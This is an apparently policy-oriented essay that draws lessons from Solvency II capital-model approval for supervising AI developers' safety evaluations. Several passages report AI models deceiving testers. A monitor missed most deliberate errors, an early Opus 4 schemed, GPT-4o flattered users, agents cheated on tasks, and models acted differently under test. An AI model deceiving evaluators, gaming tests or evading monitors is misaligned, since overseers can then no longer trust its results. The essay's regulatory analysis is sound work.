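The burden of proof matters most when the data are ambiguous. Suppose the insurer in the example applies with a correlation of zero. Twenty years of results can't distinguish zero from 0.25. Because the insurer has to justify its assumption, it needs more than those results, such as a convincing account of why the events that hurt its investments wouldn't also raise its claims. Without that, it must use a more cautious assumption or stay on the standard formula and hold 142.8. If the supervisor had to disprove zero instead, it would fail, and the insurer would hold 128.1.

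Under the EU's AI Act, a developer has a lighter burden of proof than an insurer, because the Commission needs its own evidence before it can ask for measures to reduce a risk. If an insurer's burden of proof had applied to Astra in August, OpenAI's admission that it couldn't rule out the Critical level would have been enough reason to withhold permission.

The insurer bears the burden of proof, but that doesn't settle how much proof is enough. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) says in its guidance on capital models that its decision doesn't depend on any single quantitative criterion, though it uses numerical benchmarks to find weak spots. Sam Woods, then the PRA's executive director for insurance, conceded in his letter *Reflections on the 2015 Solvency II model approval process* that "reasonable and well informed people can reach different views" on the size of a 1-in-200 shock.

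The old rules were formally stricter. A capital model had to meet in full every applicable item on an EU-wide checklist, which referred to 194 tests and standards. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Review of Solvency II* (2023), this often led to "protracted" approvals, because supervisors could not accept a sound model with one small defect. The PRA can now approve a model despite limited shortcomings if it attaches conditions, such as a requirement to hold extra capital.

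This should also make insurers more willing to report a weakness, since it no longer has to lead to rejection of the whole application. The PRA recognised the risk that insurers might submit half-finished capital models and rely on conditions to cover the gaps. It expects to catch these models in pre-application reviews, and it can still refuse permission.

### Why an approved insurer can't go back

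Once an insurer has permission to use its capital model, the PRA's rules forbid it to return to the standard formula for all or part of its SCR calculation. The EU directive has a similar rule but allows exceptions in justified cases, if the supervisor approves.

Without this rule, an insurer could calculate the SCR both ways every year and use the lower figure. That would cut its capital even if neither method were biased. Suppose each method gives the right answer on average, with independent, normally distributed errors whose standard deviation is σ. The lower of the two figures will on average fall short of the right answer by

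σ/√π ≈ 0.56σ.

If σ is 10% of the true requirement, the insurer will hold about 5.6% too little on average. With that shortfall, and normally distributed losses centred on zero, it would use up its own funds in about one year in 133, instead of one in 200. The standard can therefore end up weaker even when both methods the supervisor approved are reasonable.

The insurer must still be able to estimate its SCR under the standard formula if the PRA asks, so the PRA can keep comparing that estimate with the model's figure. The insurer can't choose which of the two to use.

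The rule doesn't stop an insurer from choosing between the standard formula and its own model before it has permission. *Bank of England approves capital models for 19 UK insurers* (Cohn, 2015) reported that the standard formula typically produced higher capital requirements than insurers' own models, which gave insurers a reason to apply. But an insurer whose own model produced a higher requirement would have had little financial reason to apply. The insurers that do apply therefore probably expect to save capital, and supervisors should read their applications with that in mind.

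AI developers can face a similar choice between methods. On the tacit-knowledge test, whether Astra reached the threshold depended on how OpenAI counted refusals. A developer free to pick its counting rule after seeing both scores could almost always find a reason to prefer the lower one, so it should have to commit to a rule before the test.

### The 2015 approvals

On December 5, 2015, less than four weeks before Solvency II took effect, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) announced that it had approved 19 capital models. The PRA's *Solvency II internal model approvals* (2015) lists their owners, which range from Prudential and the Lloyd's market to British Gas Insurance. Solvency II applied to as many as 450 UK firms, according to Insurance Journal's *Group of UK Insurers Win BOE Approval for Solvency II Capital Requirements* (2015), so about 4% started with an approved capital model.

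Many more had once planned to apply. The Bank of England had said that "around 20" insurers submitted capital models, and Cohn cited an estimate from the consultants PwC that the number of applicants had fallen from around 120. Woods wrote that a "significant number" had decided, after discussions with the PRA over the previous 18 months, to take more time, and would probably apply in 2016 or 2017. Britain had by then been preparing for the new regime for about a decade.

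The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) approved 19 of about 20 submissions. The PRA (2015) didn't disclose which applications it had rejected or which insurers had withdrawn, and people in the industry told Cohn that some capital models might have gone back for redesign earlier in the process. The high approval rate therefore doesn't show that the PRA approved nearly everything. It may have screened out weak applications before they became formal, or it may have been lenient with those that remained. Outsiders can't tell which from these figures, and a supervisor of AI evaluations should probably publish more.

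The insurers that missed the first round could still do business. Direct Line, for example, was applying to use its own capital model from mid-2016 and planned to use the standard formula until then. This fallback let the PRA tell an insurer to take another year without shutting it down. Without a similar fallback for AI, a supervisor would be under much more pressure to approve an unfinished evaluation.

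### What the work costs

Insurers estimated that a new application cost a firm an average of £20 million and a major change to an approved capital model £1.75 million, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA). They thought the reforms could cut application costs by up to 25%. Cohn reported that larger insurers could spend over £100 million and produce tens of thousands of pages of documents. These are the industry's own figures, and insurers had reason to complain about the cost, but even half of £20 million would be a lot for a small company. By mid-2023, 30 capital models had PRA approval, only 11 more than in the first round.

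The 36 people in the AI Office's evaluation unit would be badly outnumbered by applicants on this scale. If an employee costs £150,000 a year including overheads, £20 million pays for about 130 people for a year, more than three times the unit's staff. The comparison is rough because some of an insurer's money goes on consultants and software, but it suggests that a supervisor can't redo the applicants' work and must put the burden of proof on them.

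Reading the applications would also take many people. Suppose a file has 20,000 pages and a specialist can carefully read 50 pages a day. One reading takes 400 working days, so finishing it in six months requires three or four people. If ten developers applied at once, reading alone would occupy the AI Office's whole evaluation unit. AI developers' files might well be shorter, and a sensible supervisor wouldn't read every page, but the unit would still need more staff or have to stagger the applications.

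Staff at the UK AI Security Institute already test AI models themselves, so they would probably be good at spotting a weak evaluation. Reviewing applications would take them away from that testing, though, and the institute would need extra people to do both.

Approval in one country might not save work in another. The Prudential Regulation Authority was asked whether it would accept capital models that met the EU's rules, and it answered that it couldn't delegate its decision and would assess each application itself. It added that a capital model approved by an EU regulator might serve a different purpose in Britain, for example if it covered only the UK parts of a group. The second reason is weaker for AI, since a developer usually releases much the same AI model everywhere. AI supervisors could therefore reasonably share more of the work.

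### What a developer would submit

A developer that wanted regulators to rely on its evaluations could submit a file much like an insurer's. OpenAI had already published a good deal of what it would need for Astra:

| Insurer's file | Developer's equivalent | In Astra's case |
|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Harms and capability thresholds covered | Biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement |
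| Assumptions that change the SCR | Choices that could change a result | Counting refusals as successes |
| Known weaknesses | Conditions in which a test or monitor fails | A monitor caught fewer than 11% of the errors OpenAI told Astra to make |
| Validation report | Independent review of the methods, with the developer's responses | Outside organisations contributed tests, a narrower job |
| Standard-formula SCR | Safeguards that would apply without an accepted evaluation | Those for the Critical level |

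The biggest addition would be an independent review of the whole evaluation. An outside group can run an excellent biology test without examining how the developer chose its thresholds or combined the results. Confirmation that the developer had not knowingly left anything out would also be valuable, because a report can mislead even when every statement in it is true.

Internal use of AI models might be a good place to try such a file first. Large developers already send California regular summaries of the risks of such use. A fuller version could describe what the model does inside the company, which systems it can reach, how the developer tested and monitors it, and where those checks are known to fail. A regular report doesn't have to delay a launch, so developers could learn to write it, and officials to read it, under less pressure. It would also cover the weeks or months before release,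 when only the company's staff can use the model.

### Approving the method in advance

The most practical objection to copying the insurance procedure is that it's too slow. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that Astra might be Critical and published the system card on September 3. If a six-month review of those results had begun in mid-August, it would have ended in mid-February 2027. By then OpenAI would probably want to release a newer AI model.

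Insurance supervisors mostly avoid this problem by approving the method and leaving the insurer to calculate the results. Woods described this as a major change from Britain's previous regime, in which the PRA set the capital requirement itself. Its job was now to judge whether a capital model met the standards. After approval, an insurer can recalculate its SCR as its business changes without asking permission for each new figure, so a six-month review can support several years of results.

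An AI supervisor could approve OpenAI's biology tests in the same way. The approval could cover the four tests of laboratory skill, how testers prompt the AI model, the thresholds, the treatment of refusals and the rule for combining the scores. OpenAI would then apply the method to each new AI model and act on the result without waiting for another review. The supervisor would have to approve both the questions and a way of producing new ones, because otherwise a developer could train its next AI model on the test.

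This would have worked less well for cybersecurity, where Astra got every question on ExploitBench right. A perfect score shows that an AI model is at least as good as the test can measure, but not how much better it is, so OpenAI had to devise harder tests and weigh all the results together. A supervisor could hardly have approved all of that in advance, but it could have approved a rule for when a test becomes too easy. For example, the developer must then assume its AI model has reached the threshold until a harder test shows otherwise.

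A new AI model can also make an approved method stop working. The monitor that missed most of Astra's deliberate errors had worked well on GPT-5.6 Sol. A supervisor could have rightly approved the monitor on the evidence from Sol, and that approval would have been badly wrong for the next AI model. An insurer's capital model can also go out of date, but such an abrupt change would be unusual.

Permission to use a method should therefore depend on a check that it still works on each new AI model. For the monitor, the developer could repeat the experiment in which it tells the AI model to make deliberate errors, and the supervisor could set a minimum share of those errors that the monitor must catch. If the monitor met that minimum, the developer could use the approved method straight away. Otherwise, the developer would need a new review for that AI model and would have to wait six months.

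## The use test and whether results change decisions

When a supervisor approves an insurer's method in advance, it relies on the insurer to act sensibly on the results. But an insurer could meet every technical requirement with a capital model that a few specialists run once a year for the regulator, while the rest of the company uses other figures to make decisions. The use test is meant to prevent this by requiring the insurer to show that it runs its business with the model that sets its SCR.

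### What the law requires

Under Article 120 of the Solvency II directive, an insurer must demonstrate that its capital model is "widely used in and plays an important role in" its system of governance. This includes, in particular, risk management, decision-making, and how the insurer assesses its capital needs and divides capital between its businesses. The insurer must also calculate its SCR at a frequency consistent with how often it uses the model for these other purposes. An insurer that uses the model every month to set investment limits would struggle to justify an SCR that is a year old.

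*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2015/35* (2014) sets nine conditions for an insurer's capital model to count as "widely used". For example, the board must regularly discuss the results, the model must cover all material quantifiable risks within its scope, and the insurer must use it to estimate how major decisions would affect its risks and profits. The results must also "trigger risk management actions where relevant".

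Britain now has its own version in the PRA's rules:

| Rule | What the insurer must do |
|---|---|
| 10.1 | Demonstrate wide use, in much the same terms as Article 120 |
| 10.1A | Take timely and appropriate action on the results, where relevant |
| 10.2 | Calculate the SCR at a frequency consistent with the other uses |
| 10.3 | Keep the capital model appropriate to its current risks |
| 10.4 | Produce results detailed enough for management decisions, at least by line of business, risk category and major business unit |
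| 10.5 | Adjust the capital model when its activities change |
| 10.6 | Tell the PRA, and justify it, if it leaves the capital model out of any part of its governance |
| 10.7 | Keep results for different purposes consistent |
| 10.8 | Make sure the board and top managers understand the capital model |

Rule 10.1A is the hardest to satisfy with paperwork. If the results don't trigger timely and appropriate action, the capital model doesn't count as widely used, however often people discuss it. Suppose a board limits storms to 30% of the insurer's risk, and the capital model puts the figure at 40%. The board discusses this at three meetings, but the insurer renews the same policies and buys no extra reinsurance. The insurer would probably fail, despite having minutes of those discussions. It might pass if the board openly decided to accept more storm risk and raised the limit, since that is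 at least a response to the result. The rule doesn't define "timely", so the supervisor has to judge whether the insurer acted soon enough.

### Why use should make a model better

The reasoning comes from advice on the new regime by CEIOPS (2009), the committee of European supervisors that preceded EIOPA. The committee asked why a supervisor should trust a capital model that the insurer itself doesn't trust enough to use. Its basic principle was that an insurer's use of the model must matter enough to create pressure to improve it.

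An insurer that uses its capital model to run the business is supposed to have a financial reason to keep it accurate. If the model underestimates hail damage, the insurer will charge too little for hail cover and buy too little reinsurance. If it overestimates the damage, the insurer will charge too much and lose customers. Either way, somebody in the business has a reason to complain to the modellers. An insurer that calculates its SCR only for the regulator has no such reason to correct an error that lowers the requirement. CEIOPS warned that insurers in that position would have an incentive to minimise capital instead of measuring risk accurately.

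CEIOPS considered giving insurers a list of compulsory uses for their capital models, which would have been easier to enforce consistently. It decided against this because no list would suit every insurer, and because an insurer told exactly where to use its model would be less likely to build one that met its own needs. The committee wanted insurers to have "skin in the game", so it proposed nine principles and left each insurer to show how it met them. This gives supervisors more discretion, and the committee accepted that they would have to consult each other often to apply the principles consistently.

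Using a capital model can also corrupt it. CEIOPS gave the example of senior managers who set the assumptions and whose bonuses depend on the results, which gives them a reason to choose assumptions that raise their pay. The pressure to improve the model works only if the people who benefit from an error don't decide whether to correct it.

### One assumption for prices and another for capital

The test is hardest to apply when an insurer uses the capital model for some decisions but changes the assumptions. For example, an insurer that sells flood cover might expect £50m of claims next year. Its pricing team thinks claims have a standard deviation of £20m, but the team that calculates the SCR uses £15m. If claims follow a normal distribution, the 1-in-200 result is 2.576 standard deviations above the average. Ignoring other risks, the insurer would need £51.5m of capital under the pricing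 team's assumption and £38.6m under the SCR team's.

Suppose that holding capital costs the insurer 10% a year and that it adds this cost to its premiums. Leaving out expenses, the figures in £m are:

| Standard deviation | Premiums | Expected claims | Cost of capital | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 for both purposes | 55.2 | 50.0 | 5.2 | 0 |
| 15 for both purposes | 53.9 | 50.0 | 3.9 | 0 |
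| 20 for prices, 15 for the SCR | 55.2 | 50.0 | 3.9 | 1.3 |

An insurer that uses the same assumption to set premiums and capital gains nothing by picking the lower number, because it gives up in premiums whatever it saves on capital. If it uses the higher number for premiums and the lower one for capital, it charges customers for £51.5m of capital, holds £38.6m and keeps the difference in cost, about £1.3m a year.

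CEIOPS ruled this out by saying that an insurer must have "one and only one modelling framework", and EIOPA (2013) repeated the point in guidance for supervisors preparing for Solvency II. But a framework can contain many tools, and the guidance allows insurers to use other tools to make decisions as well. Prices and capital can also differ for good reasons. For example, a pricing team may look several years ahead, while the SCR covers one year.

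So the supervisor should ask the insurer to explain the £12.9m gap step by step. If the pricing team can show that £5m of it comes from looking further ahead, the other £7.9m is a disagreement about floods, which the insurer has to settle. EIOPA told supervisors to check that insurers identify such inconsistencies and treat them as possible reasons to improve the capital model.

The table also shows a limit to the theory. Using £15m for both purposes removes the reward for underestimating risk but doesn't penalise the insurer for it. Both teams expect £50m of claims, so in most years neither will look wrong. An insurer can check average claims, the main basis for its prices, every year, but it almost never sees the extremes on which the SCR depends. Reinsurance helps a little because a reinsurer has its own view of extreme floods. If the insurer's capital model makes every quote for extreme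 cover look far too expensive, the model may be underestimating the risk.

### How supervisors check, and how insurers can fake it

EIOPA suggested that supervisors read board minutes to see how directors discussed the model's results, and check whether the insurer carried out the actions it had agreed. They can also ask directors to explain the reports they requested. If a board agreed to reduce a particular risk but the capital for that risk went up, the insurer may not have put its strategy into practice. When an insurer launches a product, supervisors can compare the capital it set aside with the profits and losses that follow.

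The Prudential Regulation Authority may also speak to non-executive directors, alone or as a group, which is harder to prepare for than a request for documents. The directors don't have to be technical experts, but they should be able to explain which assumptions matter most and whose advice they relied on.

Even so, practitioners expected to rely heavily on documents. Austin, Ashcroft and colleagues (2009) surveyed UK life insurers for *Practical Implementation Challenges of Internal Models under Solvency II*, three years before the regime was then due to start. Most planned to offer board papers, minutes, packs of risk figures and short notes on decisions taken outside meetings as evidence. Some also planned to assess how every new product affected capital, or to make managers' use of capital part of their performance reviews. Only 11 of the 20 respondents had begun work on the use test.

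Austin and colleagues warned that producing management reports wouldn't be enough, although using them to monitor risks could be. An insurer can send its directors a monthly report that nobody reads, or write minutes that record a "discussion" but not what anyone concluded. It can also make a decision first and run the capital model afterwards. Some respondents said they would do this when a decision was urgent, acting on the result they expected and testing it later. That may be sensible in an emergency, particularly as 70% of respondents said their existing capital assessment took at least three months. If it became a habit, managers would be using the capital model to justify decisions they had already made.

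The survey recorded plans, so it can't show how many insurers later complied only on paper. It does suggest that supervisors should look at what happened when the capital model's results conflicted with managers' judgment, since an insurer can easily collect examples where the two matched. CEIOPS didn't want insurers to follow the results blindly, and considered it good practice to record why a decision departed from them. If the records show no conflict for years, probably nobody was consulting the model, or somebody was adjusting it until its results matched the managers' judgment, although it's possible that both were always right.

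Supervisors have to keep asking these questions after the people who wrote the guidance have left. When EIOPA consulted on shortening its guidelines, including those on capital models, one argument was that some were no longer needed because supervisors already followed them. The Actuarial Association of Europe's *Public consultation on the proposal for shortening EIOPA Guidelines under Solvency II* (2026) objected that supervisors may have good habits because the guidelines exist, and could lose those habits as staff change. That is a reason to put the duty to act on results in a binding rule, as the PRA has done.

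### Which decisions an AI evaluation should change

A developer makes several decisions that ought to depend on its evaluations, and release is only one of them:

| Decision | Result that should affect it | Evidence that it did |
|---|---|---|
| Start the next training run | Security or alignment tests fall short of what a stronger AI model would need | A later start date and the result that caused it |
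| Let staff use the AI model | It exceeds its permissions or evades monitoring | Narrower permissions before wider use |
| Protect the weights | It crosses a capability threshold | Stronger security by a set date |
| Release it, and to whom | It has dangerous abilities, or its safeguards fail | A delay or restricted access |
| Retrain it | It deceives testers or follows harmful instructions | A change in training and a repeat of the test |

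A regulator could adapt rule 10.1A and refuse to rely on an evaluation unless adverse results lead to timely action. It would need dated records, because a developer can write a persuasive account linking a test to a decision after the decision has been made. The date on the full report won't always show whether the test or the decision came first, since the EU's code of practice lets developers submit some reports after release. As in insurance, the developer should be free to depart from a result if it records its reasons beforehand.

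The regulator should also ask what the developer would have done if the test had had the opposite result. If the developer would still have released the AI model on the same day with the same safeguards, the test didn't affect the release, even if a committee read the results carefully.

### What developers have done with their results

OpenAI's handling of Astra would probably pass the use test. A reviewer can trace both the tighter safeguards and the restricted access back to particular results that came before them.

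Anthropic's recent decisions are harder to trace to evaluation results. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had delayed the main training run for its next AI model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. It had also paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into stronger capabilities. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

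The lack of an incident doesn't count against Anthropic, since evaluations are supposed to prompt action before anything goes wrong. But passing a use test requires an evaluation result that led to the action. The pause in releases comes closest to meeting this requirement, because Anthropic must have judged its filters inadequate, presumably after measuring how much misuse they let through. A supervisor would ask for that measurement and for the figure at which the pause would end. If poor test results also led to the training delay, that would be strong evidence of use. If the delay came from a general feeling that the company was moving too fast, it may have been wise, but it would be little help in judging whether Anthropic acts on its evaluations. The 14-day wait applies regardless of the test results, although it gives staff time to get them before the research begins.

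Other releases have gone ahead despite warnings. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main AI model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users excessively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained that the update had done well in standard tests and that users in a small trial had liked it. Some expert testers had said its behaviour felt slightly off, and OpenAI had no launch test for flattery. OpenAI released the update, began withdrawing it three days later and admitted that the release had been the wrong decision.

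In a sense, OpenAI did use its evaluations here, because it followed the scores, but the scores left out the risk that mattered. An insurer's capital model must cover all material quantifiable risks within its scope, partly because acting on incomplete results can be worse than treating them with suspicion.

OpenAI also released Astra after the monitor failed to catch most of Astra's deliberate errors. This result didn't have to stop the release if OpenAI had other ways to detect such errors or didn't depend on the monitor. But a low score on a dangerous-capability test is reassuring only if the AI model was trying to do well. A supervisor would want to know which of OpenAI's other conclusions relied on the monitor, and what the company changed in response to the result.

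### Whether use makes a dangerous-capability test accurate

An insurer's capital model helps it make money, while a dangerous-capability test mostly costs a developer money. The developer pays for a needless delay if the test wrongly indicates danger, but other people may bear most of the harm if the test misses a real danger and the developer releases on time.

Suppose a delay would cost a developer £100m, and releasing without it carries a 1% chance of £20bn of harm to the public. The expected harm is £200m, so the delay is worth it for society. But if the developer would pay for only a tenth of the harm, its own expected loss is £20m and, reputation aside, it would be better off releasing. It therefore has more reason to eliminate false alarms than to find missed dangers. If more decisions depended on the test, the developer would gain more from a lenient result, much as bonuses can tempt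 an insurer's managers to choose convenient assumptions.

The objection is right about the incentive, but it applies much less to evaluations that developers also use for security, product and research decisions. The closest match to insurance is probably a test of whether an AI model is safe to use inside the company. A developer that lets AI agents work on its own code and servers could lose valuable secrets if it misjudges the agents. The developer still doesn't bear all the risk, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed.

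Product decisions give a developer some reason to test behaviour accurately, since customers don't want an AI model that deceives them. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had advised against releasing an early version of Opus 4 because it schemed and deceived too readily. Anthropic attributed much of this to its willingness to follow harmful instructions, which Anthropic reduced before release. That fault mattered for both safety and sales. But commercial use can also favour worse behaviour, as when users in the GPT-4o trial liked the version that flattered them.

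In cybersecurity, customers will pay for an AI model that finds flaws in their software, so the developer wants to measure and advertise its full ability. This creates a version of the flood insurer's problem, because the developer could report one score to customers and a lower one to regulators. Suppose an AI model breaks into a test system in 20% of attempts. A safety evaluation that allows one attempt per system gives a score of 20%. If the product lets customers make ten attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is

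1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%.

With a capability threshold of 50%, the AI model looks safe by one method and dangerous by the other. A regulator could require the developer to reconcile the two figures, as an insurer must reconcile its prices with its SCR. The developer might have a good reason for the difference, for example if real defenders would shut out an attacker after the first failure. Otherwise, it should use the higher score for both purposes.

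This comparison helps much less with biological weapons. Legitimate laboratories may pay for help with experiments, so a developer has some reason to measure that skill well. But no customer needs to know how much the AI model would help a novice make a known pathogen with its refusals removed, or whether the developer set the right threshold for that danger. A use test could still show whether the developer acted on its biology results, but it would give a regulator little reason to believe those results.

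## Comparing firms on common test cases

A supervisor can't rebuild an insurer's capital model to check its solvency capital requirement. But insurers face many of the same risks, so the supervisor can compare their estimates. If nine insurers estimate that European shares would fall by about 40% in a 1-in-200 year and another estimates 20%, the tenth insurer should explain the difference, even though nobody knows the true figure.

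### The PRA's yardsticks

The PRA calls its version of this comparison the quantitative framework. Supervisors use numerical indicators where a risk is much the same across firms, according to the PRA's *Solvency II* (2024), which sets out what it expects from insurers with capital models. Woods gave credit risk, longevity (pensioners living longer than expected) and the dependencies between risks as examples of such risks. Where risks are similar but not identical, the PRA adjusts the comparison to the firm.

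Suppose the PRA thinks a 1-in-200 year would cut the value of a typical corporate bond portfolio by 12% to 16%, and an insurer's capital model gives 9%. Reviewers would first look into why the insurer's figure is lower. They might find that its bonds mature sooner than most, or that it has no good reason for the difference. An insurer whose model gives 13% would get fewer questions about bonds but could still fail for other reasons, such as poor data.

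The PRA uses the framework to diagnose problems, set priorities and help inform its decision, but never as a mechanical pass-or-fail test. It also checks whether the capital model as a whole would still work if the balance of risks changed. A model that is too lenient on bonds and too strict on shares might give the right total capital requirement today but the wrong one after the insurer sells its shares.

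Woods acknowledged "some debate with firms" about the framework during the 2015 approvals. His denials suggest firms complained that the PRA had a hidden standard for each risk and was using the approvals to raise capital requirements. He replied that the PRA had not hardened its view of key risks, and that it couldn't credibly judge a capital model without a view of the most important inputs. The PRA gave its view of some risks as a range and would change that view in response to new evidence, because it didn't claim a "monopoly of wisdom".

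I expect most supervisors to find that persuasive and most insurers to find it somewhat self-serving. The PRA had published some details of the framework in March 2015, but it explained how it had used the framework in practice only after the decisions. With the new regime about to start, an insurer whose figure fell outside the range had a strong reason to change the figure instead of arguing. The range may have worked much like a standard for that insurer, whatever the PRA intended.

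### One invented portfolio for every insurer

Insurers' results can also differ because they hold different assets and liabilities. With a benchmark portfolio, every insurer runs its capital model on the same invented assets or liabilities, which removes that source of difference. PRA rule 12.3, which comes from Article 122(4) of the Solvency II directive, lets the supervisor require insurers to do this, using assumptions drawn from external data. The purpose is to check the model's calibration and whether its design is in line with "generally accepted market practice".

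EIOPA runs the largest exercise of this kind, an annual study of market and credit risk. Its *YE2022 Comparative Study on Market and Credit Risk Modelling* (2024) covered 20 participants, mostly international groups, from seven countries. These participants held nearly all the euro investments of European insurers with approved capital models for these risks.

EIOPA built ten portfolios from made-up bonds, shares and property. Eight imitated what insurers typically hold, either across the euro area or in a particular country. The euro area portfolio was about 50% corporate bonds, 40% government bonds, 7% shares and 4% property. Of the other two, one held only government bonds and the other only corporate bonds. EIOPA then combined five of the ten with simple liabilities, scaled so that net assets were about 13% of total assets. Each insurer reported its 1-in-200 loss on every combination,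 and EIOPA expressed that loss as a share of total assets.

The results differed a lot. EIOPA measured the spread by the interquartile range, the gap between the results a quarter and three quarters of the way up the ranking. It ran from 3.8 to 9.7 percentage points, depending on the portfolio. On a balance sheet with €100bn of assets and €13bn of net assets, that is a difference of €3.8bn to €9.7bn for the same investments, or 29% to 75% of net assets. Actual capital requirements needn't differ by as much, because the study left out tax, most features of real policies and diversification with other risks.

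EIOPA could trace some of the differences in results by changing one thing at a time. Nine insurers let the discount rate on their liabilities move with credit spreads. Their results nearly agreed when the invented assets and liabilities had matching durations (roughly, the same sensitivity to interest rates), so much of their disagreement came from how they modelled mismatched durations. Insurers also agreed more about German or French government bonds than about Italian or Spanish ones, and they agreed less about corporate bonds with lower credit ratings.

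Some outliers had simple causes. Two participants had no capital charge for government bonds and instead checked regularly whether they might have to sell the bonds to raise cash. Two others modelled changes in credit spreads but not downgrades or defaults. These last two were already making major changes to their capital models and held extra margins in the meantime. National supervisors received feedback on each insurer for their discussions with it, and EIOPA says such results have sometimes led insurers to change their models.

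An invented portfolio can also be unfair. An insurer that has never owned Irish government bonds may have modelled them crudely, which does no harm in its own business but can make its model look worse in the comparison. Participants therefore rated how relevant each asset was to them, and EIOPA excluded many irrelevant results from its detailed comparisons.

EIOPA (2026) again found "moderate to significant dispersion" in some results, this time among 22 participants using year-end 2024 data. *EIOPA's Year-End 2024 Study on Market and Credit Risk Confirms the Need* (Esposito, 2026) reports that the largest differences were in familiar areas, including lower-rated corporate bonds, some government bonds and property.

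### Comparing insurers that cover different things

A standard portfolio is harder to design for non-life insurance, which covers risks such as factory damage, car accidents and lawsuits. EIOPA's *Non-Life Underwriting Risk Comparative Study in Internal Models* (2024) instead uses results that 75 insurers from 31 groups reported for their own business from 2016 to 2020. EIOPA divided each insurer's capital requirement for these risks by its premiums plus the reserves it held for claims. The average was 16.9%, and 90% of the results lay between 9% and 28.9%. Some of that range reflects real differences in risk, so a low figure is weaker evidence of a bad capital model here than it would be on a benchmark portfolio.

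The comparison still showed a difference in method. Suppose an insurer expects a profit of €10m on next year's policies and would lose €40m in a 1-in-200 year. One method measures the fall from the expected result, which gives a capital requirement of €50m. Another counts the expected profit as protection, which gives €40m. If the insurer expects a profit of €30m and would make a profit of €5m even in a 1-in-200 year, the second method gives a requirement of minus €5m.

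Two insurers reported negative capital requirements for this part of their business. EIOPA identified the treatment of expected profits as the main reason for unusually low results. Supervisors notified the outliers, and some carried out on-site inspections. The comparison seems to have worked as it should, since an insurer that had always counted profits this way might never have seen the choice as unusual.

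To compare how insurers model dependencies between risks, EIOPA puts one insurer's assumptions into another's results. Suppose insurers A and B have each simulated 100,000 years of market losses and life insurance losses. EIOPA keeps the sizes of A's losses but pairs them as B does. If B's worst year for markets is also its 40th-worst year for life insurance, A's worst market loss is paired with A's 40th-worst life insurance loss. Adding up the new pairs gives the capital A would need if it made B's assumptions about which losses occur together. EIOPA repeats this with A's other peers and sees where A's own figure falls among the results.

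EIOPA's *Study on Diversification in Internal Models* (2024) estimated that different views about dependence changed the SCR by 15–20% on average, with a wide spread among life insurers and groups. That average is larger than the increase of about 11% in the earlier example, where the correlation rose from zero to 0.25. The study used data from the end of 2019, and its second phase covered 99 individual insurers and 10 groups. Some insurers had very few suitable peers, sometimes only one.

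National supervisors investigated the outliers and could explain most of them by the insurer's risks, its modelling choices or the study's simplifications. Explaining an outlier by a modelling choice does not show that the choice was good. In one case, a supervisor's use of the analysis led to a minor change to a capital model.

### When every capital model agrees

Comparison can also push insurers towards the same answer, which may be wrong. Suppose each of 20 insurers has a 10% chance of badly underestimating its risks. If their errors are independent, about two will be wrong on average, and the chance that ten or more are wrong is about one in 140,000. If they all use the same capital model, the average is still two, but there is a 10% chance that all 20 are wrong.

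Insurers could drift towards similar results without anyone telling them to. An insurer with an unusually low result has to answer awkward questions, and one with an unusually high result learns that its competitors hold less capital, so both have a reason to move towards the middle. EIOPA regards the variety of capital models as a protection against such herding and warns that its results are not a "calibration target". That warning probably helps, but an insurer that knows its position among its peers can still aim for the middle.

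The spread in the market risk studies suggests that insurers haven't converged on one capital model, but they can still share particular mistakes. When EIOPA asked the 20 participants in the year-end 2022 study, all of them said their capital models didn't explicitly cover physical damage from climate change to the property they owned. Comparing their results couldn't have revealed the omission, because there was no outlier.

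Trade credit insurance, which pays a business when its customers fail to pay their bills, is a subtler example. These insurers have cut their cover in past recessions, so their recorded losses are smaller than they would otherwise have been. EIOPA warns that if they couldn't cut cover in the next crisis, they might face losses they would find hard to absorb. An insurer could closely match its peers and still depend on the assumption that it can cut cover in a crisis.

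Insurers can therefore build capital models to match the supervisor's exact benchmark if it is published, but they can fairly complain of a hidden standard if it is kept secret. Publishing the method and the reasons for it, but not every figure, seems a sensible compromise. When a supervisor relies on an unpublished figure to challenge a result, it should still give the insurer that figure, because otherwise the insurer has no way to reply.

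### Giving AI models the same tests

The obvious equivalent for AI is a set of tasks that every developer's models attempt under the same conditions. The UK AI Security Institute already has some. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026) describes one, an attack on a simulated company network that was well protected and had no deliberately planted way in. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded, but both versions of Astra broke through without human help in every completed run, and both did original security research along the way. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

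The institute had switched off the AI models' safeguards, and nobody was defending the network. A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than the institute had intended. The institute still considered the results to support OpenAI's Critical rating for both versions of Astra, but the error makes it harder to say how they would have done on the exercise as designed. The comparison with Sol is fair only if Sol started with the same access. Both versions of Astra succeeded every time, so the results can't be used to rank them.

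The same month, the security startup Gray Swan published a broader comparison, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026), which shows how often AI agents cheated on tasks in 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Google's two models differed so much that a regulator would learn little from a single score for each company.

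The smaller differences in scores need more careful interpretation. If every scenario has the same number of runs, an AI model that always cheats in one of 25 scenarios and never in the others scores 4%, the same as one that cheats 4% of the time in every scenario. The first has a specific fault that its developer might fix, while the second is less predictable. Some AI models may also behave better because they recognise the test. As a vendor, Gray Swan has a commercial interest in attention to AI security, so a regulator would want to see the scenarios and know whether any of the developers are its customers.

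A regulator's common protocol would have to specify many details that developers now choose for themselves, including the tools, the number of attempts, the spending limit and whether safeguards are on. It would also have to specify how to count refusals and runs that end early. Otherwise two developers could report different scores for equally capable AI models.

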